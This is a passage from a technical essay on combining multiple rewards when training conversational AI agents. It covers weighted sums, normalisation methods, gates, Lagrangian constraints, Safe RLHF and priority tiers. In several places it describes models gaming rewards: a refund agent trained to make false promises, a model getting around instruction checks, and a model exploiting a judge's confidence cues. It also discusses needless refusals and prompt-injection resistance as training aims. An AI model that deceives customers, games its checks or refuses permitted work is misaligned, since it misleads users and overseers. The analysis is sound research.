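The other safeguards in these projects cover different risks. The *SOTOPIA-RL* agent wrote toxic text no more often than its starting model and did as well on questions of common-sense morality, but an agent can deceive a buyer without using toxic language. Wang, Chong and colleagues state that they restricted their rewards to tasks and avoided optimising for emotional persuasion, but the task in a negotiation is to influence someone. SOTOPIA's score for social rules might penalise the lie about the other buyer if the judge had the facts, but neither the combined *SOTOPIA-RL* reward nor SocialRL's six dimensions include that score.

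After a conversation with a simulated partner, a designer could easily show the partner the agent's private goal and the true facts, then ask it to rate the agent again. A much lower second rating would suggest that the first depended on deception. The test would miss any lie that the scenario's facts don't contradict, and a simulated partner may penalize deception less than a real person would.

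## Adding the scores together and choosing weights

A training update needs one number for each reply, so a designer with separate scores for task completion, satisfaction and social appropriateness has to combine them. The usual way is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Developers of large language models also add weighted rewards together. For example, the developers of Kimi k1.5 added a weighted reward for length to the main reward (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026).

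In the refund example, reply A issues store credit kindly, B falsely promises cash, and C issues the credit with a rebuke. Weights of 0.5 for task completion, 0.3 for satisfaction and 0.2 for appropriateness give these totals:

| Reply | Task completion | Satisfaction | Appropriateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

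Most people would want this order, but it depends on the weights. A and B have the same appropriateness score, but A scores 1 point higher on task completion and B scores 0.5 higher on satisfaction. B therefore overtakes A once the satisfaction weight is more than twice the task weight. For example, with weights of 0.25 for task completion, 0.55 for satisfaction and 0.20 for appropriateness, B scores 0.675 and A scores 0.65, so training would favour the false promise.

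### Fitting weights to users' ratings

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues wanted a principled way to compare telephone agents with different strengths. Their example was two agents that gave train times in Italy. The careful agent checked each detail with a separate question, such as whether the caller wanted to leave from Trento. The quick agent included its guess in the next question, by asking what time the caller wanted to leave from Merano. In sample calls with the same goal, the careful agent's call took 23 utterances and the quick agent's took 10.

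To measure accuracy, the researchers compared details such as the departure city with the caller's assigned task. They used the kappa coefficient, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the share of details that match the task, and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance. In hypothetical results for 100 calls per agent, $P(A)$ was 0.795 for the careful agent and 0.59 for the quick one. With $P(E)$ at 0.079 for both, their kappas were 0.777 and 0.555. The careful agent was more accurate but slower, so which agent is better depends on how much weight accuracy and speed are given.

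PARADISE combines accuracy and costs in one performance function:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i), \qquad \mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

The costs $c_i$ might be the total number of utterances, or the number used to correct misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a count of utterances and a kappa are on the same scale. The researchers collect satisfaction ratings from callers and use linear regression to find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict those ratings.

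With invented data for 16 callers, the regression gave a weight of 0.40 to accuracy and 0.78 to corrections. The total number of utterances was excluded because it correlated almost perfectly with the number of corrections. With these weights, the quick agent scored 0.44 despite being less accurate, and the careful one scored −0.44, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

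Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, later applied the method to real calls. Twenty people made 80 calls to TOOT, a train timetable system, and the best fit was

$$\text{Satisfaction} = 0.45\,\mathcal{N}(\text{recognition}) + 0.33\,\mathcal{N}(\text{success}) - 0.14\,\mathcal{N}(\text{time})$$

where recognition is how accurately the system understood the caller. The function explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Call length had the smallest weight, although many designers at the time treated efficiency as central.

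Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used such a function as a reward. She fitted it for ELVIS, a telephone agent for reading email, and used it to score each conversation when it ended, while the agent learned which strategies to use. The training data came from 219 conversations with 73 people.

Weights fitted to one system or group of users may not suit another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up test of PARADISE on three systems. A function fitted to ELVIS calls explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction with TOOT and 36% with ANNIE, a voice-dialling system. One fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variation among experienced users of ANNIE.

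A regression also doesn't show whether a weight will still make sense once a policy is trained on it. TOOT understood callers 88% of the time when it asked narrow questions and confirmed every answer, but only 58% of the time when it let them speak freely. A policy trained on the TOOT function could therefore score much higher by asking narrow questions. Such questions might suit novices, like the people in the study, but tire regular callers.

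The method also weights every other aim only by how well it predicts satisfaction. In the customer-service chats that Bodhwani and colleagues studied, ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent had succeeded. A regression on those ratings would give task completion a weight close to zero, and the resulting reward would give reply A little advantage over reply B.

### Trying many weights with one policy

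A designer can instead try several sets of weights and compare the results. Meta did this on a small scale when it gave three chatbots different weights on heart reactions. Each setting normally needs its own training run, so a fine-grained search takes a lot of compute.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the amount of training needed by using one policy for all weight settings. The reward was the usual success bonus and per-turn penalty. For each training call, the program drew the two weights at random and gave them to the policy as an extra input, so the policy learned how to behave under different weights. They tested it on nine settings after 3,000 simulated calls, whereas training a separate policy for each setting took 9,000 calls in total.

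In each of six domains, task success rose as its weight increased, then levelled off. The researchers chose a weight by hand just past that point and trained a new policy with it. With the turn penalty fixed at 1, the chosen weights gave success bonuses of 14 to 47, compared with the usual 20.

| Domain | Success, usual bonus | Success, chosen bonus | Turns, usual | Turns, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
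| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The largest gain was for laptops, the domain with the most search options, where the bonus rose to 47. With that bonus, an extra question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 points under the usual bonus. Callers looking for a laptop have many requirements, so the extra questions were often useful.

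The search for weights made results worse in the Cambridge restaurants domain. There, the shared policy was a poor guide to how separately trained policies would behave, and the researchers chose a success bonus of 14, which was too small. They suggest setting a minimum weight on success to prevent this.

All of these calls were simulated. The method shows a designer what each set of weights would produce, but someone still has to decide whether 10 more successes per hundred calls are worth an extra turn or so in every call. Having three aims instead of two also means comparing many more combinations of weights.

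### Weights that change during training

The best weights may change during training. *SAW* (2026) describes a run in which two rewards had equal weights, but the reward for correct answers levelled off early while the one for format was still changing. Several methods therefore adjust the weights as the policy learns, unlike SocialRL, which changes them over the course of a conversation.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, developed such a method, called MORE, for sales calls and customer service at ByteDance, the company behind the Chinese video app Douyin. A judge scores each reply on qualities such as naturalness, faithfulness to the conversation and coverage of what the customer asked. For each score, MORE estimates the size of the gradient, or how strongly that score would currently change the model. It ranks the $n$ scores from the largest gradient to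 the smallest and sets the weight of score $j$ to

$$\lambda_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}(j) - 1}{n}$$

With five scores, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Li and colleagues use ranks because the gradient sizes themselves are noisy.

A score with a large gradient strongly influences the model at that moment, but it may not be the score that matters most to the customer. For instance, if every sampled reply to the refund request failed, task completion would provide almost no gradient and get the lowest weight, even though the agent needed to improve at it.

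MORE partly avoids this problem by training accuracy separately. When the researchers added the rewards for accuracy and reply quality together, both measures got worse and accuracy fluctuated more than twice as much during training. They therefore first train the model to recall and calculate with customers' details, such as the interest on a loan. They then train it to write better replies, penalising it for departing from the model produced in the first stage.

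On recorded sales conversations, removing the adaptive weights lowered the judge model's scores from 1.65 to 0.97 for naturalness and from 1.55 to 1.44 for reasoning. The same model supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain from adaptive weights could reflect its scoring biases. However, professional annotators also preferred MORE to three other trained models on a sample of 241 conversations.

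ByteDance then tested MORE on live traffic for 14 days. In the sales calls, the share of people who completed a purchase or other intended action that day rose by 16.5% in relative terms, and by 30.1% among those who answered. In customer service, satisfaction rose by 1.1% and transfers to human staff fell by 1.8%.

These live results provide little evidence about the effect of adaptive weights, because MORE replaced a scripted sales system and a search tool for frequently asked questions, and almost any well-trained language model might have improved on them. The sales figures also measure the company's goal, and people who accept an offer of credit during a call may not be better off.

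### The same weights on another scale

A weight is meaningful only relative to the spread of the score it multiplies. Suppose the shop records satisfaction from 1 to 5 and the designer forgets to convert it. The satisfaction scores in the refund example become 2.6 for A, 4.6 for B and 2.2 for C. With the same weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A totals 1.46 and B, the false promise, gets the highest total at 1.56, because a difference in satisfaction now counts four times as much.

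When a judge gives nearly every reply a high mark, satisfaction affects the total less than its weight suggests. With weights of 0.5 for task success and 0.3 for satisfaction, satisfaction scores that all fall between 0.85 and 0.95 can change the total by at most 0.03, whereas success or failure at the task changes it by 0.5. The ratio between the two effects is about 17 to 1, although the ratio between the weights is 5 to 3.

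Whatever the weights, adding the scores before comparing replies also discards information, because GRPO treats replies with equal totals the same way. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves this for any number of scores.

Liu and colleagues point out a further loss that occurs even when the totals differ. Take two replies and two pass-or-fail scores. The first reply fails both, and the second passes either one or both, for a total $t$ of 1 or 2. The mean is $t/2$, so the replies lie $t/2$ below and above it. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of replies, is $t/\sqrt{2}$. The advantages are therefore

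$$\pm\frac{t/2}{t/\sqrt{2}} = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx \pm 0.71$$

The $t$ cancels, so a reply that passes both tests gets no more credit than one that passes a single test.

### Normalising each score separately

In GDPO, Liu and colleagues calculate an advantage for each score first and only then add them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is reply $j$'s score on aim $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all replies in the group. A final step rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger. In the example with two replies, passing one test now earns 0.71 and passing both earns 1.41. It also no longer matters whether satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5.

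GDPO doesn't recover every difference between replies. If two equally weighted scores add up to the same total for every reply, one score falls exactly as much as the other rises, and their advantages cancel. Liu and colleagues present a three-reply case of this kind as one that GDPO would resolve, but the advantages sum to zero there too.

In the refund example, separate normalisation changes the order of the replies. The table uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 throughout and leaves out the final rescaling, which doesn't affect the order.

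| Reply | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +1.21 | +0.34 |
| B | 0.45 | −1.24 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.63 | +0.02 | −0.20 |

A still ranks first, but B, which contains a false promise, now ranks above C, which contains a rebuke. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the task scores most because they have the widest spread. In terms of the original scores, the satisfaction weight therefore ends up slightly larger than the task weight. A designer who switches to separate normalisation has to choose the weights again for this reason.

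Dividing by the spread can also exaggerate a trivial difference, as in ordinary GRPO. Suppose C contained only a slightly stiff phrase and scored 0.8 for appropriateness instead of 0.2. Its total would rise from 0.63 to 0.75, but its separately normalised advantage would stay at −0.20 because it would still have the lowest appropriateness score of the three. C would therefore rank below a reply that makes a false promise, even though C is honest and almost polite.

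Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tasks that a program can check. In a test of calling software tools correctly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a simpler remedy, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

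They also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, one small model solved 29.8% of the problems before training but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. Training with GRPO cut the overruns to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. With two other models, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on some tests.

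The maths experiments also show that changing a weight can have little effect when one aim is much easier than another. The models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy dropped at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a model exceeded the length limit, and overruns clearly increased only at 0.25. A conversational agent might likewise learn a friendly tone long before it learns to handle refunds, and a modest cut in the weight on tone might not shift its training towards refunds.

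### Scores that rise and fall together

Two scores may largely measure the same thing. A judge's marks for warmth and for empathy, for example, will probably rise and fall together, so a sum that includes both counts friendliness almost twice. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, examine how such correlations affect training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, and the square of that number is the sum of all the covariances between scores:

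$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_l R_l\Big) = \sum_l \sum_m \sigma_l\,\sigma_m\,\rho_{lm}$$

Here $R_l$ is a score after weighting, $\sigma_l$ is its standard deviation and $\rho_{lm}$ is its correlation with score $m$. Positive correlations between scores raise the variance of the total, so GRPO makes a smaller update for the same difference in total score. Negative correlations lower the variance and make the update larger. But a score with a wide spread can outweigh these effects. In an example with three scores, one accounts for about 91% of the variance, so a strong correlation between the other two has little effect on it.

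CorrGRPO removes the standard deviations from the denominator and keeps only the correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l (R_{l,i} - \bar{R}_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so the method never changes which of two replies to a prompt ranks higher. In the refund example, C stays ahead of B. The method only changes how strongly each prompt's replies affect training relative to other prompts' replies. Scores that duplicate each other still count twice in the total, and a satisfaction score on the wrong scale still ranks B first.

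Hu and colleagues report gains on code, tool use and security. Across four coding tests, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.5% of problems on average with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

The security task comes closest to a conflict between conversational aims. The agent earned one reward for completing the user's task and another for ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. These rewards can conflict because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure but useless. On a test the models hadn't trained on, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On the security test from the same source as the training data, the larger model did slightly better with GRPO.

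### Mixing policies after training

All these methods still combine the scores before the model learns from them. In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, proposed training a separate policy for each reward and combining the policies when the model writes. They call the method PRISM. It also trains one negative policy, which learns the kinds of reply that do badly on any of the rewards. At each step, every policy gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and PRISM adds them up:

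$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ comes from the policy for reward $k$, $z^{-}$ comes from the negative policy, and $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The policies share one language model, each with its own learned prefix next to the prompt. This saves memory, but the model still processes every token once for each policy.

The main attraction of weighting policies is that a designer can change the weights after training. In a test with three rewards for tool use, Liang and colleagues gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. The model did best on each measure when the matching policy had the larger weight. A shop could in principle make its agent more formal for complaints than for general questions without training two agents.

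Liang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless, a task closer to ordinary conversation. The scores are averages of helpfulness and harmlessness on three sets of prompts.

| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | 3.26 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
| GDPO | 3.20 | 3.53 | 5.56 |
| PRISM | 3.41 | 3.65 | 5.61 |

PRISM's lead is small but consistent. GDPO did no better than a plain sum here, so its advantage on maths and tool use may not carry over to the graded scores that reward models produce. PRISM's largest gain came on science questions, where one small model scored 62.7 overall with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO. Much of that gain came from following the answer format, and for a larger model PRISM beat the best alternative by only 0.6 points.

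Mixing policies still requires choosing weights. A policy trained only on satisfaction would learn to promise the cash refund, so the other policies would need enough weight to override it. Combining policies token by token could also produce a reply that starts by offering store credit and ends by promising cash. Tests on short factual answers probably wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Balanced policies that no weights will select

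Some balances between two aims can't be achieved with any set of weights. Suppose a shop can choose between three policies for its conversational agent, with made-up average scores for task completion and satisfaction.

| Policy | Task completion | Satisfaction | Sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
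| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Indulgent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three policies are on the trade-off frontier, because switching from any one to another improves one aim only by worsening the other. Yet the balanced policy never has the highest weighted sum. The strict policy scores highest when task completion gets more than half the weight, the indulgent policy scores highest when it gets less than half, and the two tie at 0.55 when the weights are equal. On a graph of the two aims, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the other two, so the frontier bends inward there, and a weighted sum can't select a policy in such a dip.

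The weighted Tchebycheff method can select the balanced policy. It takes a policy's shortfall from the best available value on each aim (0.9 for both here), multiplies each shortfall by that aim's weight, and scores the policy by the largest result, with lower scores being better. With equal weights, the balanced policy scores best because its largest shortfall before weighting is 0.4, while the strict and indulgent policies each fall short by 0.7 on their weaker aim.

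*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the two formulas in small artificial environments with known frontiers. The weighted sum had trouble finding policies in the dips. The Tchebycheff formula found many more of these policies but missed some. Such formulas can also be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one nonlinear alternative whose updates became too noisy for the algorithm's usual safeguards to control.

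The problem arises only when the aims conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Tchebycheff formula to improve agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. On one coding benchmark, the search ended with a single harness that was best on both aims, so there was no trade-off to balance. A conversational agent that learns to explain store credit well may also improve both task completion and satisfaction.

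One could also object to the example itself, because the shop could use the strict policy for a random half of its customers and the indulgent one for the rest. The average would be 0.55 on both aims, which beats the balanced policy. A language model samples its replies, so it could learn to do something similar on its own. If only averages matter, using the weighted sum loses nothing. But half the customers would usually get the right outcome and resent how they got it, and the other half would often leave happy with their problem unsolved. A weighted sum of averages can't ensure that every conversation is acceptable on both aims, so a shop that wants this has to set a minimum for each conversation.

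## Gates, constraints and priority orders

A gate sets such a minimum. It is a condition that a reply must meet before its other scores count, and the simplest way to build one is to multiply:

$$R = g\,(w_s s + w_a a)$$

Here $s$ is satisfaction, $a$ is social appropriateness, and $g$ is 1 if the shop's records show that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. In the refund example, $g$ is 1 for A (store credit, kindly explained) and C (store credit with a rebuke), and 0 for B (a false promise of cash).

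| Reply | $g$ | Reward, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

B scores 0 at any satisfaction weight, but in the weighted sum it scored higher than A whenever satisfaction had more than twice the weight of task completion.

Developers of coding agents use the same device. *ReCode* (2025) scores a program by running tests on it and uses a learned model to score the reasoning behind it. The reasoning score counts only if the program passes its tests, because if the two scores were simply added, the policy could raise its reasoning score without writing better code. Han and colleagues at Meta similarly suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

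### When every reply fails

A gate gives every failed reply a score of 0, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when every reply in its group fails. In groups of eight, this happens about 6% of the time if the policy succeeds on 30% of replies, and 66% of the time if it succeeds on only 5%.

A gate on task completion also gives no reward to an agent that fails but is honest about it. An agent that admits it can't issue the credit and passes the customer to a colleague scores 0, the same as one that lies.

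Reflection AI dealt with both problems when it trained Beam to admit ignorance on factual questions. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0.5 and a wrong answer scores 0, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The early model hardly ever declined, so reinforcement learning had almost no refusals to reinforce. The company first trained it on examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to answer. As with its other tasks, the company also discarded questions on which every sampled reply received the same reward.

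A shop could give the same middle mark to an honest handover. More marks aren't necessarily better. An earlier version for Beam used five marks to distinguish confident answers from hedged ones, and the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

### Limits enforced by a moving penalty

Some requirements concern how often something happens. A shop might accept that its agent will occasionally make a promise it can't keep, but want this in at most 5% of replies. Constrained optimisation states the limit directly. If $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost (here 1 for a false promise and 0 otherwise) and $d$ is the limit, the aim is

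$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

Training turns this into a single quantity with a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on the cost:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$$

After each round of training, the program compares the measured cost $\hat c$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat c - d)\big)$$

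The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it.

Suppose satisfaction is the only reward, so A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.9 before the penalty. The table shows an invented run with $d = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$.

| Round | $\lambda$ | B's reward after the penalty | False promises | Change in $\lambda$ |
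|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 30% | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 36% | +0.31 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 38% | +0.33 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 30% | +0.25 |
| 5 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 12% | +0.07 |
| 6 | 1.21 | −0.31 | 3% | −0.02 |

False promises become more common until $\lambda$ passes 0.5, the difference in satisfaction between B and A. After that, A gets the higher reward. Because the policy takes time to change, $\lambda$ overshoots 0.5 and then slowly falls. If it drops below 0.5, B gets the higher reward again, so in the long run $\lambda$ tends to hover around that value. The designer didn't have to calculate this value, only choose the 5%.

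### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Annotators ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the questions raised agreement among annotators to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% when they gave one overall preference.

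The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, with positive costs for harmful replies and negative costs for safe ones. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the final model much more helpful. The improvement wasn't due to the multiplier alone, because each round used new labels and later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

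A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and the moving multiplier gave a better balance than any of them, as judged by GPT-4. However, they tested no weights between 2 and 5, and a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer.

The Safe RLHF researchers originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most 0, but this was too hard to train, so they limited the average cost. An average can hide individual harms. For example, one reply with a cost of 6 and two with costs of −3 average 0. Scoring each reply as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise prevents this, because a very safe reply can't offset a harmful one. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use this scoring in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, so their limits apply to the rate of violations. *Reinforcement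 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses Safe RLHF's lack of a formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

GRPO creates a problem of its own for the multiplier. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that reads images and text, with separate limits of 10% on harmful help and on needless refusals. For a harmful request, the reward was $1-p$, where $p$ is a scorer's probability that the reply gives real help. Adding the penalty makes this

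$$r = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p$$

Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ increases the differences between replies' scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the increase cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. In Han's runs, the multiplier rose above 3 but harmful help did not fall. The cancellation is only partial when the reward and the penalty measure different things, but Girgis and colleagues show that changing one multiplier then also changes the effective weight of every other term. To fix this, they normalise each score separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does.

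The scorer also has to estimate rates accurately, which ranking replies well does not guarantee. Han's scorer put the rate of refusals of harmless requests at 18% when the true rate was 2%. The multiplier therefore kept pushing down refusals that were already rare, which worked against the limit on harmful help. Han corrected the scorer with about 200 labelled replies per question.

| Training, average of three runs | Harmful help | Needless refusals |
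|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The refusal figures come from only 100 harmless requests. The same error could easily arise in a shop. If a judge mistook an honest offer of store credit for a broken promise, the penalty would rise without limit, and the agent might stop offering anything.

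### A separate reward for each kind of prompt

Multipliers take time to tune and can interact. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, avoid them with Mixture of Judges, a method Meta later used for its chatbots trained on users' heart reactions. Several judges, some programs and some language models, check each reply. A reply that fails any check gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, its reward is the estimated probability that it beats a stored reference reply. In one version of the training, if no sampled reply passes, the model learns from the reference reply instead, as long as the reference reply passes.

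The method also sorts prompts into five groups, each with its own reward model and judges. Factual questions in general chat go to a helpfulness reward model and to judges that check for accuracy and needless refusals. Maths problems go to a program that checks the answer, and requests for dangerous information go to a safety reward model and a safety judge.

Sorting prompts into separate sets reduces direct conflict because irrelevant scores no longer affect a reply's reward. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reward that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, which may suit a question about Abraham Lincoln but could favour a detailed answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. With separate sets, replies to the bomb request never earn a helpfulness reward. The sets still have weights, since one model learns from all of them, but those weights no longer determine whether a dangerous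 reply scores higher than a refusal. Sorting helps much less with the refund request, where all three aims apply to the same reply.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with this method and compared it with PPO on a single merged reward model. On a test of writing short Python programs without worked examples, the PPO model's score fell from 51% to 0.2%, while the best version of the new method reached 63%. The two methods differ in several ways, but when the researchers removed only the judges from the new method, coding scores also collapsed after about 180 training steps.

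The judges didn't remove the conflict between safety and needless refusals. The three versions of the method differed in their training algorithm.

| Version | Safety violations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| CRPG | 5% | 4% |
| CRRAFT | 2% | 12% |
| CODPO | 1% | 24% |

### Beam's tiers and double gate

A priority order ranks the aims themselves, so that a lower one can't override a higher one. Reflection AI defined three tiers for Beam:

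1. Invariants hold without exception, whatever a user or developer asks. They are safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant.
2. Commitments are accuracy and following instructions.
3. Defaults apply in the absence of other instructions. They cover helpfulness, including how thorough, efficient and proactive replies are.

In the refund example, B's false promise breaks a commitment to accuracy, and its warmth can't make up for that. Beam's training gives each principle its own tasks and rewards, much as Mixture of Judges does, and the company used regular human checks to adjust the balance. If the priority order were itself the reward formula, the smallest difference in safety scores would outweigh any difference in helpfulness, even if it were only noise.

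In the instruction-following tasks, a reply must pass two gates to earn a reward of 1, and otherwise earns 0. A Python program checks whether the reply meets the request's constraint, such as a required length or a forbidden word, and a judge checks whether it genuinely addresses the request. Reflection AI added the judge because training with the program alone taught the model to get around the request, the same fault that Yoon and colleagues found.

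Another set of tasks has rubrics with about 22 criteria each and an all-or-nothing reward. This reward produced fully correct replies more often than averaging the criteria or mixing partial credit with an all-or-nothing score.

### Questions that spread to other conversations

Beam also trained on tasks with simulated customers who sometimes left out necessary information at the start, so some required a follow-up question. After this training, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Separate prompt sets keep the rewards apart, but the same model learns from all of them, so a habit rewarded in one set can spread to the others.

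To repair this, Reflection AI added two graders to the reward for helpfulness, which comes from a judge's comparison with an anchor reply. One flags unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions or praise of the reply's own quality. The other flags withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason. Each grader produces a factor that multiplies the preference reward:

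$$R = r_{\text{pref}} \times f_{\text{unnecessary}} \times f_{\text{withheld}}$$

The company based each flag's weight on its precision, the share of flagged replies that people agree are faulty. As an invented example, suppose people confirm 90% of the flags for needless questions but only 60% of those for unwarranted refusals. The designer might then multiply the reward by 0.5 when a reply is flagged for a needless question and by 0.8 when it is flagged for an unwarranted refusal. A reply with a preference reward of 0.8 would drop to 0.4 if flagged for a needless question, and to 0.32 if flagged for both faults.

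These factors work as soft gates. A flagged reply can still win if it is much better than the others, which makes sense when the flag may be wrong. Precision doesn't measure how many faults a grader misses, so a grader with excellent precision could still leave most needless questions unpunished. Reflection AI reports that the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and requests for clarification. Because the graders apply only to the helpfulness reward, the customer tasks can still reward a question the agent needs to ask.

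### False alarms, thresholds and the edge of the limit

A mistaken check does more damage in a gate than in an average. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a reply has met. With 22 criteria and independent errors, a flawless reply loses its whole reward 36% of the time. If the reward were the average over criteria, the same errors would reduce it by 2% in expectation. Beam's results suggest that an all-or-nothing reward can be worth using despite this noise. Random errors partly cancel out over many replies, but a judge that always fails a blunt, honest style would steadily train the agent out of it.

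The opposite error is also possible. If the agent gets a failed task past the check, B passes the gate and earns 0.90 with equal weights, well above A's 0.65. A gate prevents satisfaction from compensating for a failure only if the check detects the failure.

Some checks have a natural threshold, such as whether the credit reached the account, but appropriateness does not. If a designer requires a score of at least 0.5, a reply that scores 0.49 receives nothing and one that scores 0.51 receives its full reward, although no judge is that precise. In the earlier weighted sum, the same difference would change the total by only 0.004. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) replaces an all-or-nothing decision to refuse with a penalty that grows with the severity of the unsafe content, so the model can still earn some reward for a safe partial answer.

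Once a reply passes a gate, passing by a wider margin adds no reward, so any remaining conflict with another score pushes the policy towards the threshold. A multiplier adjusted during training has a similar effect, because it shrinks when the policy is within the limit. In the third round of Safe RLHF, training mostly held harmlessness steady and improved helpfulness. A weighted sum keeps rewarding further improvement, but it also lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another.

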